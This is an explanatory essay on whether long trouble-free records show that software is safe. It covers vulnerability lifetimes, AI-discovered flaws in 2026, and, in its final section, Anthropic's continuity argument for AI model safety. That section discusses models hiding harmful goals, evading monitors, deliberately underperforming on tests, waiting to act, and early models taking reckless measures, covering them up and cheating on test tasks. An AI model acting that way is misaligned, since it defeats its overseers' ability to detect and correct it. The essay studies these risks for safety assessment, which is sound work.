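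Both sides expect to learn much less from history when a danger is new. Ćirković and colleagues note that the distant past generally contains little information about human-made hazards, and Thomas writes that we have little evidence about new kinds of catastrophe.

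## Does software become more secure as it ages?

Many software projects keep every past version of their code, so when somebody finds a vulnerability, researchers can often work out how long it had been there. Their studies show that in some projects, reports of flaws in old code become rarer, which fits the common belief that old software has few flaws left because people have had years to find them. But a typical vulnerability lasts for years, and researchers can date only the ones that somebody has found.

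### How researchers date a vulnerability

Developers log each change to their code, with its date, in a version control system. A vulnerability's lifetime is the time between the change that introduced it and the change that fixed it. Researchers can often identify the fix because its description cites a public vulnerability list or a bug report. To find the change that introduced the vulnerability, they look up which earlier change last modified each line that the fix altered.

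It is often unclear when a flaw was introduced. Suppose a fix deletes three lines, two from 2012 and one from 2016. The 2016 change may have created the flaw, or it may only have renamed a variable. A cautious researcher can choose the later date, which gives a minimum lifetime. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins others had already traced. It underestimated the average lifetime by almost a year. Their own method averages the candidate dates, giving more weight to changes that touched more of the relevant lines. It would date the flaw in the example to 2013.

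That method overestimated the average vulnerability lifetime by 117 days; the true average was 1,248 days. Its estimates for single vulnerabilities were often wrong by two years or more, but the errors largely cancel out in large groups.

No method can date a flaw that nobody has found. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD could not have appeared in any study before 2026.

### Do reports become rarer?

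In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a piece of software at a constant rate for long periods. If they do, years of finding and patching flaws have hardly reduced the number left. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter looked for a decline in this rate for OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They reasoned that if even OpenBSD showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either.

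"Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?" examined 15 versions of the OpenBSD operating system, covering May 1998 to November 2005. The study merged the project's own list of vulnerabilities with four public databases and traced each flaw through the code by hand. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, 87 (62%) were already in the first version studied. Old code was not unusually bad, since at least 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed since the first.

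Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. A statistical model fitted to the data gave a rate of one report every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end. It also estimated that people had found 68% of the original flaws, which would leave about 40 still in the code. But even among the original flaws found during the study, half took more than 961 days to find.

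Ozment and Schechter point out that readers cannot tell from vulnerability reports how many people searched for flaws, for how long, or how skilled they were. If half as many people had been looking in the second half of the study, reports would have halved even with no fewer flaws to find. The flaw that an AI model found in 2026 was in the code for most of the study period but is not among the 140 flaws in the study.

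Some evidence suggests that the number of reports depends on effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and fewer for each of two server programs, Apache and Tomcat. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. This may be partly because a rush of reports draws in more developers.

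In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added Firefox data from 2011 to 2020. Known vulnerabilities per line of code fell with almost every OpenBSD release, and Firefox showed a similar pattern. The researchers conclude that both became more secure with time, although newly written code showed no steady improvement.

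Some of that fall would appear even if nothing had improved, because people have had less time to find the flaws in recent releases. Suppose every release contains 100 flaws that take four years to find on average, and each flaw is equally likely to be found on any day.

| Age of the release when the study ends | Flaws that people have found by then |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 92 |
| 5 years | 71 |
| 1 year | 22 |

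Shi and colleagues warn that, for this reason, the last few releases may look more secure than they are. With lifetimes this long, the effect goes back further. They also found almost ten times as many known vulnerabilities per line in Firefox as in OpenBSD at the same age, but note that more people use Firefox, so more people may be searching it for vulnerabilities.

### The quiet months after a release

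In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) found that the wait for a release's first vulnerability was usually longer than the further wait for its second. They call this early quiet period the honeymoon. It is surprising because a new release should be easiest to attack on its first day, when nobody has fixed any of its flaws.

Researchers collected data on 700 releases of 38 popular products, including Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server. They counted only vulnerabilities that had a demonstrated practical attack. The median time from release to the first such vulnerability was 110 days. In 62% of releases, the first vulnerability took longer to appear than the second did after it, and the median ratio of the first interval to the second was 1.54.

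If people found flaws at a constant rate, the wait for the first flaw would be longer than the wait for the second in half of releases. If they found the easy flaws quickly and then had to work harder, the first wait would be longer in fewer than half. It was longer in 62%, which is only modestly above half but is evidence against the theory that people find the easy flaws first.

Clark and colleagues think attackers need time to become familiar with a product. In their data, 77% of the first vulnerabilities found in a release also affected earlier versions, so people had overlooked them at least once. The honeymoon was also less pronounced for these inherited flaws than for flaws new to the release, which makes sense if attackers already knew the old code. Alternatively, tools built to find one flaw may help find the next, or news of the first flaw may attract more attackers.

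The effect depends on what counts as a first vulnerability. Some releases were open to an already published attack on the day they came out. When Clark and colleagues took these into account, the median wait for the first vulnerability fell to 83 days. The median ratio of the first wait to the second fell to 1.0, so the first wait was typically no longer than the second.

A software product's early record can be misleading. People found only 28 vulnerabilities in Windows XP in its first year. When it had been on sale for six years, they found 119 in a year, about four times as many, although many of its flaws had presumably been there all along. Microsoft compared the 119 with the 66 found over the same period in Windows Vista, which was then in its first year, and credited its new development process for the difference, even though XP's own first-year count was lower than Vista's.

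### How long known vulnerabilities last

Alexopoulos and colleagues conducted the largest of these studies, linking 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects to the changes that fixed them. The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or just over four years, and the median was 1,078 days.

The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution. This is the pattern that would result if every flaw had the same chance of being found on any given day, however long it had already been there. Under it, the chance that a flaw is still unfound after *t* days is

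e^(−*t*/*m*)

where *m* is the average lifetime. With an average of 1,501 days, people find half of the flaws within 1,041 days. The curve fits the data well up to about 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years.

If the same lifetimes held for every flaw, including those that nobody has found, a given flaw would have a chance of e^(−3,650/1,501), or about 0.09, of staying unfound for ten years (3,650 days). For OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption, the chance would be 0.25.

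| Project | Average lifetime in days | Chance that a flaw stays unfound for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium (the basis of Google's Chrome browser) | 758 | 0.01 |
| Firefox | 1,339 | 0.07 |
| All vulnerabilities together | 1,501 | 0.09 |
| Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) | 1,733 | 0.12 |
| Apache web server | 1,900 | 0.15 |
| PostgreSQL (a database) | 2,337 | 0.21 |
| OpenSSL | 2,602 | 0.25 |
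| PHP (a programming language for websites) | 2,872 | 0.28 |
| tcpdump (a tool for inspecting network traffic) | 3,169 | 0.32 |

The 0.09 chance of still being there after ten years applies to a single flaw. If developers put 20 such vulnerabilities into a program ten years ago, the chance that all 20 are gone is only about 0.16. At OpenSSL's average, that chance is less than one in 200.

A buyer cannot tell from the figures which project is safest. A short average vulnerability lifetime may mean that people search the code well, or only that the code is young, since a vulnerability can't be older than the program it is in. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore advise against ranking projects by lifetime alone.

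### The flaws that nobody has found

The ten-year chances are too low because the data leave out every flaw that was still undiscovered when the study ended. An infusion pump left the record when it broke down, but a software flaw enters the record only when somebody finds it, so the longest-lived flaws are the most likely to be missing.

One cause is the study's end date. Suppose developers introduce a batch of flaws five years before that date, and such flaws last ten years on average. By the time the study ends, people will have found only 39% of them, after an average of 2.3 years. A researcher who averaged those lifetimes would conclude that such flaws last 2.3 years instead of ten.

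A longer study would gradually correct that error, but it would not reveal flaws that nobody's methods can find. Suppose some share of flaws is like this, and the rest have the lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured.

| Share of flaws beyond current methods | Chance that a flaw stays unfound for ten years, at the overall average | The same, at OpenSSL's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.25 |
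| 10% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 25% | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The measured lifetimes would be the same in every row, so analyzing them can't show which row is right. Finding out requires searching old code with a better method.

Within Linux, Firefox and Chromium, Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference in lifetime between types of vulnerability, such as memory errors and failures to check input. They took this as a sign that all the vulnerabilities in a project are about equally hard to find. That may be true of the ones people found, but a flaw too hard for anyone to find would not be in the data.

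### Why the vulnerabilities people fix are getting older

The average lifetime of the vulnerabilities that developers fixed rose by about 43 days a year. The increase was clear in Chromium, Linux and the Apache web server. Four other projects also showed an increase, but with less data, and the remaining four, including Firefox, showed no particular trend.

Alexopoulos and colleagues considered two explanations. In the optimistic one, developers now introduce fewer vulnerabilities than they fix, so they are working through a backlog of old ones. A Linux developer argued this in 2010, when new analysis tools were finding very old flaws. In the pessimistic one, developers introduce vulnerabilities at least as fast as they fix them, and the ones they fix are older simply because the code is older.

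They favour the pessimistic explanation because of the shape of the distribution of vulnerability lifetimes. If developers were introducing fewer flaws, young vulnerabilities should become scarce among those they fix, and the curve should change shape. Instead, it remained exponential while lifetimes slowly grew longer. This is a good reason to doubt that developers have stopped introducing flaws. It is weaker evidence about how many old flaws remain, because the curve also depends on where people search.

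Alexopoulos and colleagues also compared the age of vulnerabilities with the age of the code as a whole, with more encouraging results. In the four projects where they measured this, vulnerabilities were younger on average, so people were finding more flaws per line in newer code. The gap widened over the years in Chromium. The researchers suggest that the oldest parts of such projects may be maturing, with hardly any vulnerabilities left.

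They acknowledge that people may find few flaws in the oldest code because nobody is looking there, but they do not believe people search old code very differently from even older code. Yet the same paper cites research advising testers with limited resources to concentrate on recently changed code, and any tester who follows that advice will find fewer old flaws. Clark and colleagues add another reason for doubt, quoting the makers of a bug-finding tool who saw customers respond to a thousand or more reported bugs by recording the existing ones and fixing only new ones. Changing code that had worked for years seemed riskier to them than leaving a bug in it.

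### Evidence from Android

The best evidence that old code improves comes from Android, Google's operating system for phones. Much of Android is written in C and C++, languages in which a mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite the wrong part of memory. Around 2019, Google began writing more of Android's new code in languages that prevent most of these mistakes, such as Rust, and left most of the old code in place.

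Google (2024) reported that memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 76% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The number of these vulnerabilities fell from 223 to fewer than 50 over the same period, according to The Hacker News (2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 the share dropped below 20% for the first time.

Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024. If that code had kept producing vulnerabilities at its old rate, the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities could not have fallen so far. Google's figures imply that other kinds of vulnerability rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 114 in 2024, so a general loss of interest in searching Android can't explain the drop. Searchers might have turned away from the old C++ code in particular, and Google says its separate efforts to make that code safer may also have helped.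 Even so, a fall this large is hard to explain unless people were running out of memory-safety flaws they knew how to find.

Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities have a half-life, so the old ones disappear once developers stop adding new ones. In a passage quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, Google says code "matures and gets safer with time, exponentially". It estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code.

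Google calculated both numbers from average lifetimes rather than by counting flaws in old and new code. The lower one comes directly from the average of 1,501 days, so it leaves out flaws that nobody has found. If a quarter of all flaws were impossible to find with current methods, new code would have only about 2.1 times as many flaws as five-year-old code. Google also overstates the 2022 study's result when it cites the study as showing that the vast majority of vulnerabilities are in new or recently modified code. Half of the vulnerabilities in the study were almost three years old or older when developers fixed them.

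New code also contributed a great deal to Android's improvement. Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw, which Google caught before release, in about five million lines. People have had less time to find flaws in the Rust code because it is younger, but that could hardly explain a several-thousand-fold difference. Confidence in the Rust code comes mainly from how the language works. Google contrasts relying on the language's design with trying to predict future security from past performance.

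More recent numbers are harder to interpret. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports more fixes in one month than the roughly 150 vulnerabilities that Google's figures imply for all of 2024. The two counts may not cover the same components. We also can't tell from a monthly total whether the flaws were in old or new code, or whether Android had become less secure or people were searching harder for flaws.

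### Effort as well as time

These findings fit together if the chance of finding a flaw depends on how much people search and what methods they use, as well as on how long the flaw has been there. Software does not become safer during years when nobody searches it for flaws. Even steady searching removes only the flaws that the searchers' methods can find.

Suppose a program has 100 vulnerabilities and its developers add no more. People can find 80 of them with existing methods, and each year they find a fifth of those that remain. No one can find the other 20 until the eleventh year, when a new tool finds half of them.

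| Year | Vulnerabilities found that year | Vulnerabilities left at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 84 |
| 5 | 7 | 46 |
| 10 | 2 | 29 |
| 11, with the new tool | 12 | 17 |

By the tenth year, the program is safer, because 71 of its 100 vulnerabilities are gone. But reports have fallen even faster, from 16 a year to two, so anyone who judges by reports will think the program is safer than it is. Another ten years of the same searching would miss most of the 29 vulnerabilities that remain. The jump in reports in the eleventh year does not mean that the program has got worse.

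The declines in OpenBSD reports and in Android's memory-safety flaws resemble the first ten years of this example. The honeymoon is also consistent with the example if people search a new release less, or less skilfully, until they know it better.

Open-source projects began to use modern fuzzing widely in about 2016. A fuzzer is a program that automatically feeds huge numbers of varied inputs to other software and checks for crashes. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the average lifetime of memory-related vulnerabilities to rise at first, as fuzzing exposed old flaws, and then to fall considerably, as it caught new ones early. They found neither change in Linux, where memory-related vulnerabilities followed the same trend as the others.

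Fuzzing may still have been useful. One fuzzing tool had led to fixes for more than 3,000 Linux bugs, but the study did not count most of them because they never received an entry in the public vulnerability list. Some would have been new flaws that developers fixed before the next release, a benefit that a study of listed vulnerabilities would miss.

Fuzzing also kept improving. Of the five longest-lived vulnerabilities whose origins were known for certain, four were memory-related flaws in Linux that had each lasted more than 13 years. A fuzzing tool had found two of them in the code that handles USB devices. One researcher had already reported a batch of flaws in that code in 2017 and another in 2019. Another team then built a fuzzer that imitated USB devices and found more flaws in versions of Linux that people had already fuzzed extensively.

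Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that the label "already fuzzed" can be misleading, even for a fairly small part of a complex system. A buyer who wants to rely on a program's age should therefore ask who has searched it for flaws, how recently and with what tools. An answer that was reassuring in 2025 may no longer be, because in 2026 AI models began to find flaws that decades of searching had missed.

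## What did closer searches of old, trusted software find in 2026?

In early 2026, AI-assisted searching sharply increased the scrutiny of old software while the code stayed the same. This was close to a controlled test, because any old flaw it uncovered had been present throughout the years without incidents.

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, the AI company whose model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic gave the model a copy of a program on an isolated machine and briefly asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model first rated each file by how likely it was to contain one. It then examined the files one at a time, starting with the highest-rated, and ran the program to test each suspected flaw. Finally, another copy of the model checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs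 on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the crash flaw.

### Old flaws in well-known software

| Software | Age of the flaw | Scrutiny before 2026 | What the flaw allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 27 years | Three decades of audits by its developers | An outsider could crash the machine |
| Linux kernel | 23 years | Many people reviewed and fuzzed the kernel, though perhaps not this part of it | An outsider could read sensitive memory |
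| FFmpeg (software that encodes and decodes video) | 16 years | Fuzzers ran the faulty line millions of times | A malformed video could crash the program |

Carlini found the Linux flaw with an earlier model that was already on sale, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026). He had never found a flaw of that kind before, and the model helped him find several. When he tried models released six and eight months before this one, they found only a small fraction of what it had.

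The FFmpeg flaw survived heavy testing because real videos never trigger it. FFmpeg divides each frame into pieces called slices and numbers them. It also uses one very high number to mean "no slice here". Real videos have a handful of slices per frame, so their slice numbers never get that high. In a frame with an enormous number of slices, a real slice gets the reserved number, which causes an error that can crash the program.

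Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. But each run checked the line only for the slice numbers in that video, and a randomly generated video would hardly ever have enough slices to trigger the flaw. Human reviewers probably missed it because the line is a common programming shortcut that works for every ordinary video. By the rule of three, five million runs without a crash would put the chance of failure below about one in 1.7 million. That estimate could well be right for ordinary videos, but someone who knows about the flaw can trigger it every time.

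Part of FFmpeg's clean record also predates the vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues trace the original mistake to 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code around it, so the seven years before that are not evidence that the later version was safe.

### How many of the findings are real?

In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update reported that the model had found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected vulnerability that nobody has yet checked. According to the dashboard text quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), 281 projects had received reports, though Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives that figure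 as the number of projects searched.

Outside security firms had checked 1,900 of the candidates and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. It is unknown how many of the other 21,119 are real flaws. If the same rate held for them, the total would be about 20,900. If only one in ten were real, it would be about 3,800. Help Net Security reports a warning from the security company Echo that the checked candidates were unlikely to be a random sample. Anthropic prioritizes the candidates that look most serious, so the confirmation rate may not hold for the rest.

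By November the numbers had grown, as the public dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026) shows.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic's count of confirmed findings includes real bugs that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check. Carlini and colleagues say that many of the flaws they found were ten or twenty years old, but the dashboard doesn't break down its totals by age.

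Critics think Anthropic has oversold the results. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that the company was asking people to trust it without details. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 fixed vulnerabilities in Anthropic's public ledger, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

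The count of 217 understates the number of repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that it includes only patches marked "fixed" in the ledger, and that Anthropic knows of 629. That is still only about one in eight of the reported findings. Anthropic attributes the low share to a shortage of people to check and repair flaws, and some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly.

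The model's severity ratings also seem too high. Among the findings that *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) could compare, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A model that reads the source code may lack information about how people set up the software, or what access an attacker would need beforehand.

Repairs by a program's own developers are better evidence of real flaws than counts of candidate vulnerabilities, because developers have good reason not to spend time on false reports. According to Anthropic's May update, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model. Firefox had already had years of outside attention, yet its earlier reports had greatly understated how many flaws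 remained.

### Surviving scrutiny and surviving without it

Skilled people searched OpenBSD for flaws for three decades, so there was better evidence of its safety than there is for a program that has no known flaws because nobody looked. But the audits were evidence only against flaws that the auditors' methods could find.

A simple calculation shows the difference. Two programs each have a 50% chance of containing one serious flaw. If there is a flaw, there is a 70% chance that it is a kind that human auditors and fuzzers could find. Auditors search the first program thoroughly enough to find 99% of such flaws, and nobody searches the second. An AI model that can find 80% of flaws of either kind then searches both programs.

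| What people know | Probability of a flaw in the audited program | Probability of a flaw in the unsearched program |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No flaw has come to light before the AI search | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| The AI search also finds nothing | 0.06 | 0.17 |

The audits were worth doing because they more than halved the probability of a flaw. Another thirty years of the same audits would leave it at about 0.23, because almost all of the remaining probability comes from flaws that auditors cannot find. One search with a different method would achieve more than those thirty years of audits.

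OpenBSD's developers have long recognised part of this problem. They write that their audits uncovered entire new classes of flaw, and that they often had to go back over code they had already audited. Over time they found fewer problems, and the ones they found became more obscure. The flaw the AI model found fits that trend. It required two separate mistakes, the first of which was usually harmless, and a condition that looks impossible to someone reading the code.

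Merritt Baer, a security executive quoted by VentureBeat (2026), says that when companies claim to have scanned everything, they mean they have scanned "for what our tools know how to see". VentureBeat also describes a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that let outsiders take full control of a machine. Professional testers usually skip the file-sharing service that contained it, so its long survival is weaker evidence of limits in their methods. The Linux flaw was in the same kind of service.

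The new searches also produced evidence for some old records. In a thousand runs on OpenBSD, the remote crash was the most serious flaw the model found. That supports the project's claim that outsiders can very rarely break into a standard installation, though a stronger model might find a way in.

The record of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, also held up fairly well. Cornelißen describes how hours of checking reduced five supposedly confirmed findings to one low-severity vulnerability. Anthropic later sent 45 more reports. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had analysed 34 of them by November. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. These results are reassuring for curl's users, because a powerful new search that finds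 little is much better evidence of safety than another year without incidents.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

The flaws described so far were mistakes in code, even those that Mythos Preview found in encryption software. One of these, in wolfSSL, a library on billions of devices, would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. Developers could fix it with a patch.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each company, during tests of models it had not yet released, had discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. The mathematics itself is at fault, not the code, and the statement describes the weaknesses as ones that "have always existed". *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) connects the findings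 to a warning that the US National Security Agency had issued three days earlier.

Ordinary use had almost no chance of revealing such weaknesses, because someone who can read an encrypted message need not disturb it, and the sender and receiver would see a normal exchange. Billions of apparently safe messages are therefore almost no evidence that the encryption is sound. People trust it for the reason stated in the joint statement, that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them."

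That is a much better reason than long use, but it has the same limit as OpenBSD's audits. The attempts had failed because of the methods people had at the time. Once two companies had models that were better at mathematics, both found weaknesses.

The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't yet judge how serious the weaknesses are. In their joint statement, the companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Even so, both plan to move their own systems to newer encryption standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now. Those standards are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics, and the findings do not affect them. That gives some assurance, but a report that the same models had searched the new standards thoroughly and found nothing would give more.

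### Was the old record wrong about the risk?

Hardly any of these flaws are known to have been attacked. VulnCheck linked 442 entries in the public vulnerability list to Anthropic and knew of attacks on only two of them. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the share was about 1% in July for all flaws found with AI. A defender of clean records can argue that if attackers have ignored nearly all of these flaws, people who trusted the software were not taking much of a risk.

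By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities recorded in 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited stayed near 1.4%.

Even at a steady 1.4%, the number of exploited vulnerabilities would have risen from about 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026 because the total grew. That comparison is uncertain. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities and attacks, does not divide one count by the other, because the list has grown partly as more organisations have been allowed to add to it. Attackers have also had little time to exploit recent entries.

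The number of known attacks is also a minimum, because an attack is counted only if somebody notices it. In November VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a medical records system, just after publishing a batch of vulnerabilities in it. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that the first attacks came within 24 hours and the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days. The US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities still listed none of the OpenEMR flaws when Baines wrote in early December.

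Even with these corrections, the old records may have measured past risk quite accurately. Suppose that before 2026 there was a 1 in 500 chance each year that an attacker would find and use a particular flaw. A program with that flaw would have had a 95% chance of going 27 years without such an attack, and anyone who judged its yearly risk to be low would have been right. If cheap searching then raises the yearly chance to one in three, the same program, with its code unchanged, has only about a 30% chance of getting through the next three years.

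Those means changed quickly. On CyberGym, a test of whether models can find vulnerabilities, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the best results rose from under 20% in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers with no security training could ask Mythos Preview to find a serious vulnerability in the evening and have a working attack the next morning. Few people used to have the skill for such work, which had protected old software in a way its record didn't show.

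Anthropic is not the only company able to find such flaws. VentureBeat describes tests by AISLE, a security start-up, in which a small model that anyone can download reproduced the core of the analysis of the OpenBSD flaw. Recognising a flaw that someone has already located is easier than finding it in a whole operating system, so this result alone does not show that a small model could have discovered it. Independent discoveries are stronger evidence. VulnCheck notes that AISLE had found and supplied a fix for a flaw in OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. By September, Garrity had counted 18 of Anthropic's published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. If several defenders can find the same flaw independently, attackers probably can too.

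Cheap searches also help defenders, who can remove a flaw for everyone with one repair. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, but think the transition may be difficult. Attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Mike Riemer of the software company Ivanti told VentureBeat that they can do this within 72 hours, while a Cisco executive said that many customers install patches only once a year.

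According to Plura, developers fixed the OpenBSD flaw with three lines of code two weeks before Anthropic announced it, so users who installed updates promptly were already safe. But users of the hundreds of other projects in Anthropic's ledger mostly cannot tell whether their software contains one of the unpatched flaws, because Anthropic keeps a project's name secret until the disclosure period ends.

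## What does trouble-free deployment show about an AI model?

AI developers also cite clean records, but often those of earlier models, because a new model has no history of its own. Their reasoning, the continuity argument, is that a new model is probably safe because many people used similar earlier models without any sign of a particular danger.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) applies the argument to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the old OpenBSD flaw. It focuses on the risk that the model has a harmful goal, which it pursues consistently across many situations and may try to hide. A model with such a goal might quietly weaken safety research or leave a hidden way into Anthropic's systems.

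### The continuity argument

The argument has four steps.

1. Earlier models, up to and including Claude Opus 4.6, could not reliably hide harmful goals across heavy use.
2. If any of them had been pursuing such goals, people would therefore have seen warning signs.
3. Nobody saw any, so Anthropic's way of building models tends to produce models without such goals.
4. Mythos Preview resembles the earlier models in the parts of its development that matter most here, so it probably has no such goals either.

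Anthropic treats trouble-free deployment as some evidence of safety, but not as proof. Mythos Preview was a bigger advance on Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been on their predecessors, so Anthropic gave this evidence less weight than before. It put more weight on monitoring the training data and on checking that training tasks did not reward the model for seeking power. It rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for previous models.

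Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, written two months earlier about Opus 4.6, warns that this is "not a fully general form of argument", because nobody can use it to declare all future models safe in advance. It works only if the earlier model had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and showed no warning signs when people looked for them. Engineers set similar conditions for calling a component proven in use.

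### Could the earlier models have hidden a harmful goal?

Anthropic's tests suggest that its models are bad at keeping secrets. In one test, an investigator tried to extract a password the model had been told never to reveal, and no recent model could reliably keep it secret through a long conversation. In another, the model had to complete a harmful side task during ordinary work without alerting a monitor. Earlier models almost never managed this when they wrote out long reasoning, and Mythos Preview managed it about 3.8% of the time. Models also struggled to act at a chosen low rate, which a model would need to do to misbehave too rarely for anyone to notice. A model with these weaknesses would probably give itself away at some point in millions of conversations.

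A model could deliberately do badly on such tests. Anthropic cannot rule this out but considers it unlikely. The research organisation METR, which tests the abilities of AI models and reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, was less sure than Anthropic that the model was unable to hide its goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) cites preliminary results in which the previous model, Opus 4.5, sometimes seemed able to evade monitoring when it did not write out its reasoning. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) suggested that training might teach a model simply not to voice harmful reasoning, in which case the model would not need an elaborate plan to conceal its goals.

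The hardest case is a model that waits to act on dangerous goals. Anthropic acknowledges that a model might decide it must not risk being caught, and so do nothing, or act only in ways that would go unnoticed for many months. Good behaviour in use would then not be enough to show that its goals were safe. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) described a similar possibility, in which a model has dangerous goals but has not yet been in a situation where acting on them would make sense. It thought this would require implausibly strong awareness and reasoning for the models of the time. Anthropic also thinks it very unlikely that any model up to Opus 4.6 adopted such a strategy without some earlier model trying it clumsily and being caught.

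Suppose an assessor considers three possibilities for an earlier model. If it has a harmful goal and acts on it carelessly, it has a 1% chance of a clean record. If it has no harmful goal, or has one and waits, a clean record is certain.

| | Probability before use | Probability after a long clean record |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful goal | 90% | 98.8% |
| Harmful goal, acts carelessly | 9% | 0.1% |
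| Harmful goal, waits | 1% | 1.1% |

The record is valuable because it cuts the probability of a harmful goal from 10% to 1.2%. But almost all of the remaining probability is that of a model that is waiting to act on such a goal, and another year without incidents would not reduce it. The 1% in the table has to be based on other evidence, such as tests of how well models keep secrets, and it should rise as models get better at keeping them.

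### What counts as a warning sign?

Someone must also have been in a position to notice any incidents. Anthropic does not monitor all use of its models, but it expects affected users to report many of the most serious incidents. It also estimates that outside research on its released models is equivalent to dozens of people looking for serious problems full time. Together, these are good ways to detect incidents in which a victim knows what happened. In 2025, METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, and to share them with reviewers, if it wanted to base an argument on not having found any.

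People also watch less closely when they keep finding nothing. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, usually asks staff to approve commands that they have not already allowed. Anthropic found that these reviews were weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because reviewers had hardly ever found anything malicious. Most users also let the tool change code without asking.

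It is less clear which observations should count as warning signs. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and in rare cases they seemed to cover this up. Anthropic found no evidence that the behaviour served a hidden goal, since the model was usually open about what it did and was trying to complete its assigned work. METR, however, called similar behaviour in Opus 4.6, such as cheating on test tasks, weak evidence that the model had some misaligned goals. In one set of tests, METR found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, though it had not tested the two in quite the same way.

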